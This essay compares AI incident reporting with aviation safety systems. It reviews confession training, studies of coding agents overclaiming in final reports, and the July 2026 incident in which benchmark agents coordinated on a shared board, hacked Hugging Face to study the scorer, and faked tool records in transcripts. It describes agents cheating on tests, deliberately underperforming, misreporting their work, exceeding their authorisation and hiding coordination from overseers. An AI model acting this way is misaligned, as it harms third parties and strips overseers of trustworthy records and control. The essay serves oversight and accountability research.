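OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model's own account more reliable by training it separately. The company used a version of GPT-5 Thinking, and the method works like this:

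1. The model answers a request, and training rewards the answer for correctness, style, helpfulness and other qualities.
2. A system message then asks for a confession report about that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction and constraint the answer should have met, including implicit ones. It assesses whether the answer met each of them, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgments.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is, and how well it covers the uncertainties.
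5. The score affects only the confession. It cannot raise or lower the reward for the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the labels weren't reliable. In its confession, it admitted that it had missed the word counts.

Barak and colleagues argue that even when a model cheats on a task, telling the truth is usually the easier way to score well on the confession. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling them. Training then favours the trick. If a false denial in the confession also has a 50 percent chance of success, the model does better by admitting the trick whenever the judge can confirm an admission more than half the time. Confirming it should be easy, because the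 model can point to the line of code that implements the trick.

OpenAI tested this argument by using a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The tasks required sentences of certain lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with false labels like those in the letter. The confessions became more accurate anyway, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This supports the theory, but failures in word counts are unusually easy to confess to.

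The broader tests used data sets that were unlike the training data and designed to provoke scheming, cheating, broken instructions and invented facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 22 percent if it broke them in 20 percent of cases, and 8.8 percent if it broke them in half.

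According to OpenAI, when the model failed to confess, it was usually because ambiguous instructions had confused it or it hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. The captain of Lion Air 043 similarly left the stick shaker out of his report because he thought he understood what was wrong. Rewarding a pilot or a model for honesty can't fix this kind of omission.

Barak and colleagues found another weakness when they compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Confessions improved on most evaluations but seemed to get worse on one that tested deliberate underperformance. Its prompt included a warning that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit, a reason that investigators can't get from a log.

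Confessions also did worse than traces in many tests of whether a monitor could detect that a hint or bias had influenced an answer, though they helped in some cases. Barak and colleagues consider those tests a poor match for confessions, which are supposed to report wrongdoing. Because a confession follows a fixed structure, it may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about, which a trace might reveal by accident. But confessions worked even when the model had written no trace, so they could remain useful if traces become unreadable.

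OpenAI ran these experiments itself and describes them as a proof of concept that used relatively little computing power and data. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. The paper's method instead puts honest reporting in an add-on that stays off while the model does its main task.

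### How this compares with protecting pilots

Barak and colleagues compare a confession to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward it got by cheating. Pilots' reports to NASA are a closer comparison. Confession training gives the model roughly what Reynard called use immunity, because nothing in the confession can be used to lower the answer's score. The judge scoring the answer can still lower its score if the judge independently detects the cheating, just as the FAA can investigate a pilot if it hears about a violation from a controller.

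Confession training resembles NASA's reporting system, but its protection has to achieve something different. Pilots won't write reports unless they believe the promise of protection, which is why their reports go to NASA. If confession training works, it works because of how the rewards add up, and the model doesn't have to fear a penalty or believe a promise. Fifty years of experience with NASA's system are therefore weak evidence that confession training will succeed.

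The waiver for pilots covers only inadvertent violations, while confession training covers cheating that the model has clearly planned. By Barak and colleagues' argument, confession training should work best on such cheating, because obvious cheating is easy to prove.

Unlike the reports NASA receives, a model's confession is scored. The scoring rewards satisfying the judge, which isn't quite the same as being honest. If the judge can confirm admissions more easily than denials, it could reward a model for admitting too much. OpenAI found that confessions were mostly accurate, but Llama's false admissions are a reason to keep checking whether confessions are true.

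Confessions have one clear advantage over pilots' reports, which is that a developer can request one after every answer. Pilots choose which events to report and can leave out most of what the flight data show. Developers could use confessions to estimate how often something happens, provided that someone checks a sample of them against the logs.

### Final reports against action logs

Most users see only an agent's final report, which is not a trained confession. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked such reports against the agents' logs. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews. The files in each task were short enough for a model to read all at once. The researchers ran each task 20 times per model,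 but Google's Gemini refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as opened if the log showed that the agent had seen a single line unique to that file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The files also contained planted defects, which show how much the gaps mattered.

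| Files opened, and what the agent reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| All files opened | 366 | 32.4% |
| Some unopened, and the agent admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Some unopened, and the agent did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Some unopened, and the agent claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew to look further. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything, and their users had no such warning.

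Using more agents did not solve the problem. In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers required the main agent to delegate work to other agents. The agents opened more files, but when a review was still incomplete, 83 to 100 percent of the reports were misleading, depending on the model.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. The researchers made the tasks large and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

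Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate for everyday use in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the preceding records and found that 162 of them, or 37 percent, made at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. In a separate collection of claims that users had challenged and agents then conceded were wrong, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. In one of these cases, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong place.

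Like the Lion Air captain's log entry, agents' reports leave out a great deal. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and that the average report referred to about one action in 11. A report that covered every action would be as long as the log, so these omissions are alarming only when the few claims that remain are wrong. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" although the log showed that it had searched the test files but never run them.

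Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. They reduced each plan P, log L and report R to a sequence of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

Drift = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence that both records contain in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run, only reads, and then reports that it wrote and ran. Both reported steps are in the plan and neither is in the log, so the drift is 1 − 0 = 1. The researchers found no general drift, but the score rose as agents departed further from their plans.

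The formula itself produces part of that rise. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the drift can't be above zero. The categories are also so broad that, in the refund example, repairing the code and deleting the test would both count as writing, and the measure would miss the false claim. The drift may be real, but this is weak evidence for it.

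An agent's admissions seem more reliable than its claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. Nine reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed the work was complete. Another 21 admitted that the work was partly unfinished or had failed, and the records contradicted none of them. The numbers are small, but the result makes sense because an agent that has learned to look successful has little reason to invent a failure. Llama's false admissions came in reply to pointed questions, whereas these agents were reporting on work they had just done.

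Users can have claims of success checked automatically. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log, guided by a list of common errors. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When they gave the same model the same records and only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60 percent. Using the detector takes little effort compared with the follow-up in the challenged cases, which took users an average of 4.3 further messages.

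A detector of this kind depends on the harness having recorded what really happened. That is a reasonable assumption for most coding sessions, but in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to Smyth and colleagues, some of the agents' transcripts contained faked tool calls.

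## The Hugging Face investigation and the SAFE reporting proposal

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, were taking a hacking test run by OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. About 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on July 8 they began leaving each other messages in a shared software repository, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents used this message board, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flags,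 but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's servers, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI was storing transcripts of its agents' actions without knowing what the agents were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. An internal alert on July 19 led staff to the evidence, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Nobody read the Lion Air data either while the aircraft was in Jakarta overnight. But OpenAI had more reason to check its records, because it had told its agents to hack and had removed some of its usual safeguards, while the engineer in Jakarta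 had only an ordinary log entry to work from.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and talked at some length with nine of its researchers.

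The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing an agent's actions and full reasoning trace, and a copy of the message board. Most of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. A few thousand more items probably belong to one group or the other, which brings the total to over 70,000.

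The investigators matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, much as the NTSB aligned the data from flight 1549's recorders to a single clock. This let them see both what an agent had told the others and what it was working on at the time.

OpenAI at first gave the investigators only about 80 transcripts, then roughly 200 more, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the senders of only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI indicated that the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

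When the investigators repeated the test on the full set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. For six others they found the agent but not the action, and for one they found neither. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the messages. That is a little too confident, since one miss in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 5 percent, though even then few messages would lack a known agent.

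OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back. The original plan was for two days, and they learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### Missing times and lost activity

Time is the first item on the American list of flight data recorder parameters. The agents' transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available.

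The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example by running a command that prints the date. If the agent saw time t(a) at step a and t(b) at step b, they placed a step k between the two at

t(k) = t(a) + (t(b) − t(a)) × (k − a)/(b − a)

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260. The formula assumes all steps take the same amount of time, so it puts step 220 at 14:10. If step 210 was a command that ran for 20 minutes and the other steps were short, step 220 actually happened at about 14:23.

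The investigators checked the method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours out. These results overstate the method's accuracy because clock readings tend to come in clusters. OpenAI also retrieved 20 exact times, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

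Such estimates are good enough for following an attack over several days, but less useful for deciding which of two agents did something first. For instance, three agents seem to have falsified a tool record before the agent that announced the technique to the others did, but the investigators could not rule out an error in the times.

The transcripts are also incomplete. Each agent worked in a container, a closed-off software environment, and some containers reset during the test. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but not its posts on the board. One agent found its own messages and noted that it did not remember sending them. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity from the transcripts. An unknown share of transcripts also end too early.

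The cockpit audio from Air Canada 759 was also lost, but in this case a second record, the message board, survived. Without it, nobody could have counted what the resets had erased.

The copy of the board does not include everything the agents communicated, because some also used other channels, such as sharing files through outside services. By July 19, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but they could not rule out later changes because they had no transcripts from those last days.

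### Transcripts that agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, contain false tool records, which show a command that did not run or a result that the command did not produce. In one case, the recorded command should have printed the word "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of this kind.

The agents' goal was to fool the scorer. They had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would review their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. But OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

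Captain Gibson said he erased his cockpit tapes because of how others might use the conversations. The agents' tampering also began with a belief about who would read the record. A developer who grades agents on their transcripts therefore gives them a reason to falsify evidence that an investigator will need later. Keeping separate copies for grading and investigation would help only if the agent could not affect what goes into either. A hash chain would not have exposed the agents' false entries, because they were already false when the software stored them.

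The agents showed no such interest in altering their reasoning traces, though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. The investigators are not sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their traces, so the models may have learned to write them without accounting for a grader.

As a result, the reasoning traces often revealed the tampering. The agent that got "SPOOFTEST" then wrote that the trick had worked, which exposed the action log as false. This reverses the refund example, where the action log exposed a false statement by the agent. A recorder that leaves out reasoning traces, as Agent Flight Recorder does, would have lost this evidence. The agents' earlier tool calls do show the preparations for the tampering, but those preparations are complicated, and the AI system that searched for them missed several cases.

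There may have been better forgeries that nobody noticed. Wijk and colleagues doubt it, because they would expect some cases between a crude test and a perfect forgery, and they found none. That argument is reasonable for the days up to July 13, but the inquiry did not cover the following week, when the agents got further into OpenAI's own systems.

### A model that nobody could question

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, for "highly persistent internal model". Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted HPIM and blocked its own researchers from accessing it, so the investigators could not query the model or run it again.

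Locking the model away was a sensible precaution. Losing the chance to interview it was probably not serious, because a model asked weeks later has little to go on beyond the transcript. Losing the chance to replay its tasks matters much more, because an investigator could have given HPIM the same tasks with one change at a time and counted how often it still tried to cheat. The changes could have included a program that it could really break into, or a note that nobody would grade the transcript. OpenAI could have allowed this in an isolated environment with simulated tools. Outsiders cannot easily try the experiment on another model either, because, as Forlini points out, OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its 37-page report.

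The reasoning traces were the closest substitute for an interview. An AI system sorted the motives in the traces of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, and an agent could have more than one.

| Motive in the reasoning trace | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer, or reach it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain passwords or shared infrastructure | 66 |
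| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help the other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The main motive, to make answers the agents already had look legitimate, is still believable because the agents' actions support it. They could already calculate the flag for any task, and one of them had confirmed that the method worked, so they had little use for an answer key. According to Forlini, news coverage had generally described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, but that description leaves out this motive.

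The traces also showed what the agents knew. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and took no part in it. Another suggested emailing a researcher from a hijacked account to ask for access to data. It dropped the idea after a third agent, which had found the stolen passwords for Hugging Face, objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person). The action log alone would have shown that no email was sent, but not that two agents had discussed sending one.

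### AI readers that took the agents' side

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, the whole set would come to about two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 65 working years to read it all.

The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Sol went through every section of every transcript looking for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. It listed the relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5. Other copies of Sol then studied the highest-rated entries, along with a random sample, and wrote up their findings.

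The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the three people involved could check, though they did catch some mistakes. One AI reader had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

A subtler problem was that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, and described the change as "isolated diagnostics". The AI reader that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. It argued that the agent had approval from others on the message board and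 that, for all the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved as well.

That defence is poor because the agents on the board were running the attack and could not give permission on Hugging Face's behalf. An agent with the owner's approval would also not need stolen credentials. The investigators saw no sign that either reader was lying. The transcript may have contributed to the error, because it contains the agent's reasons for every step and nothing from the people on the other side.

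The NTSB reduces this kind of risk by having several people with different interests listen to a cockpit recording together. Sol was reading largely about models of its own kind, and had itself powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it could have deliberately misled them and that they might not have noticed. Having another company's model read a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, but the only models they mention using as readers are OpenAI's.

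The bias matters most for one of the more reassuring findings, the AI readers' report that agents often reasoned about getting around automated security checks but hardly ever about deceiving people. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and it may be correct, but the AI readers had also looked at a deceptive label on a malicious change and failed to call it deceptive.

The investigators think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI readers. Both statements are plausible, and the second means that future inquiries of this size will have the same problem.

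### How the terms compare with an NTSB inquiry

The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. Airbus ran simulations of flight 1549 and provided its training centre for the tests. But US law lets the NTSB demand evidence, and the agency decides what to examine and publish. The investigators at OpenAI had none of these powers.

| | Inquiry at OpenAI | NTSB inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | Chosen by the NTSB |
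| Period | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI | As far back as the NTSB finds relevant |
| Evidence | Whatever OpenAI supplied on request | Recorders that NTSB specialists read themselves, and documents it can subpoena |
| Control of the text | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | The NTSB writes and approves the report, but may not release cockpit audio |
| Funding | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | Public money |

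OpenAI used its right to remove text from the investigators' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from reasoning traces. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained HPIM and how often containers reset. In return for this right, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether anything important was missing. They wrote that, apart from what they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a decent safeguard because readers at least learn where the gaps are.

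The limits on scope did more damage. The seven questions covered which models had taken part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. The investigators could say that the impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating, but they could not examine how training had produced agents that reacted this way. The questions also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. An NTSB inquiry would treat such matters as central. After flight 1549, the agency looked well beyond the flight itself and criticised pilot training and the certification of the aircraft.

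Critics objected to the scope, and some also argued that an inquiry does not count as independent if the company under investigation can edit the result and decide whether to invite the same people again. Others said the agents had begun coordinating before the period under study, so the investigators should have insisted on seeing how the coordination began or withdrawn. One suggested considering a law requiring AI companies to accept investigators after a sufficiently serious incident.

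METR explains in a footnote that it accepted mainly because its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from sharing information about serious incidents. The investigators say these considerations influenced their judgment while they were drafting and agreeing on redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also believe that bringing in outsiders early is valuable and that OpenAI set a good precedent by sharing so much.

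The investigators were probably right to accept. If they had refused, the public would have had only the accounts of OpenAI and Hugging Face, and OpenAI's included none of the agents' messages. The critics are still right about independence. Readers can allow for a limit the investigators describe, such as the choice of dates, but not for an unknown number of small decisions about wording. The report is most reliable on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. It is not evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are adequate now, because the investigators were not allowed to assess them.

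### SAFE's proposed duties

On August 4, 2026, between the investigators' first and second visits, a group of technology companies proposed a permanent way to share information about such incidents. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, invited comments on a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The proposal comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Hugging Face helped write the draft.

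SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. Its reviews would cover the model, its safeguards and tools, the software it ran in, the monitoring, the people operating it and any outside suppliers. OpenAI had excluded much of this from the METR inquiry. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for other companies to use.

Axios reports that participating companies would also have to preserve detailed records of what went wrong. The Hugging Face incident shows why these records are useful. On June 26 an agent gained administrator access to the shared repository, where agents were already leaving messages for each other. On July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests and fixed the weakness, and on July 6 it switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages. It restarted testing on July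 7, and the agents had a new message board within about a day. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, so they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step occurred in that period.

This was the kind of near miss that SAFE is meant to collect, and it came two weeks before the attack. The October 1974 report about the Dulles approach might have saved another airline's flight. An OpenAI report in early July could have warned other companies, but the danger then was inside OpenAI. The report would have helped OpenAI only if writing it had prompted someone to ask what the agents were saying to each other.

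### The deadlines

The draft sets several time limits. Cybersecurity Dive and its sister publication Channel Dive describe the middle three in the table. TinyFish, a company that develops web agents, also lists the first and last.

| Time limit | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Tell the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
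| 4 business days | File a confidential report with SAFE |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, subject to security, legal and similar limits |
| 90 days | Report on progress with repairs |

OpenAI found the evidence on July 20. If these limits run from the day a company discovers the incident, its confidential report would have been due on July 24 and its preliminary findings on August 19. Its full report came a week after the August 19 deadline, but its staff described the incident publicly at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, which would arguably have met the requirement for preliminary findings.

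If the four days instead ran from the break-in on July 11, the report would have been due on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. So a deadline can only make a company report an attack it has already noticed. The NTSB had the same difficulty with Air Canada 759, which it heard about only after the recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach.

### What SAFE takes from aviation, and what it leaves out

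The Linux Foundation names NASA's reporting system, ASRS, as a model for SAFE and describes it as a confidential, voluntary system for analysing and responding to flight accidents. The description is wrong about accidents, because ASRS is for hazards and mistakes that did not end in one.

Under SAFE, a company would report a near miss confidentially, as a pilot does, but would have to publish findings about an attack within 30 days, which is closer to the AAIB's preliminary report on Air India 171. Combining confidential reporting with required publication could discourage companies from reporting near misses, because they might worry that a confidential report would become public. SAFE could reduce this worry by stating exactly which events require publication.

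SAFE also differs in who writes the report. A pilot who writes to NASA was in the cockpit and describes what he saw and thought. Under SAFE, the company would write the report, and the agent's own words would appear only in the records the company preserved. The company would have to reconstruct what happened from those records, with all the defects of the transcripts at OpenAI, and it has a reputation to protect. SAFE's reports would therefore be more like those an airline's safety department writes from flight data than those its pilots write.

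The SAFE draft leaves the reporting to companies, with good reason. The investigators used AI to search all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a person to the hacking or cheating. The search found between three and six, and none of them tried. One reasoned that reporting the exposed passwords was not its task, and another could not see anyone to notify. Some instead raised the problem on the message board, which other agents read. A confession after each task, like those OpenAI has trained models to write, might have caught some of this, but many of these runs lasted for days and ended without warning. Developers could also give agents a clear way to alert a person during a run, and test whether they use it.

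SAFE also lacks the legal protection that made ASRS work. TinyFish quotes the SAFE draft, under which "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a company had preserved. TinyFish expects companies to respond to that risk, presumably by keeping fewer records or reporting less.

A blog post by a company in the business is not strong support for that prediction, but the prediction fits Reynard's view that a system like ASRS needs the rule against using reports as evidence. A voluntary alliance cannot make such a rule, because only legislators can decide what courts and regulators may use.

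Full immunity would also be unfair to victims. If SAFE had existed in July and had shielded OpenAI from all claims, Hugging Face would have lost its right to sue over the attack by OpenAI's agents because OpenAI had filed a report. A narrower law could protect the report but leave the logs available to courts. A company would then risk little by explaining candidly what had gone wrong, and an injured party could still use the logs to prove its case. Companies would still have an incentive to keep poor logs, so the law would also have to require them to keep adequate ones.

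The proposal also falls short on independence. NASA has no power to punish pilots and does not compete with airlines. The Linux Foundation says that SAFE should have independent governance, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. But companies that sell AI products and security software wrote the first draft, and they would be reporting to a body that their own alliance had set up. However strict its confidentiality rules, a company may hesitate to describe its worst failure to an organisation in which its competitors have seats.

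In August 2026 SAFE was still a draft open for public comment. It had no launch date, and companies could not yet file a report.
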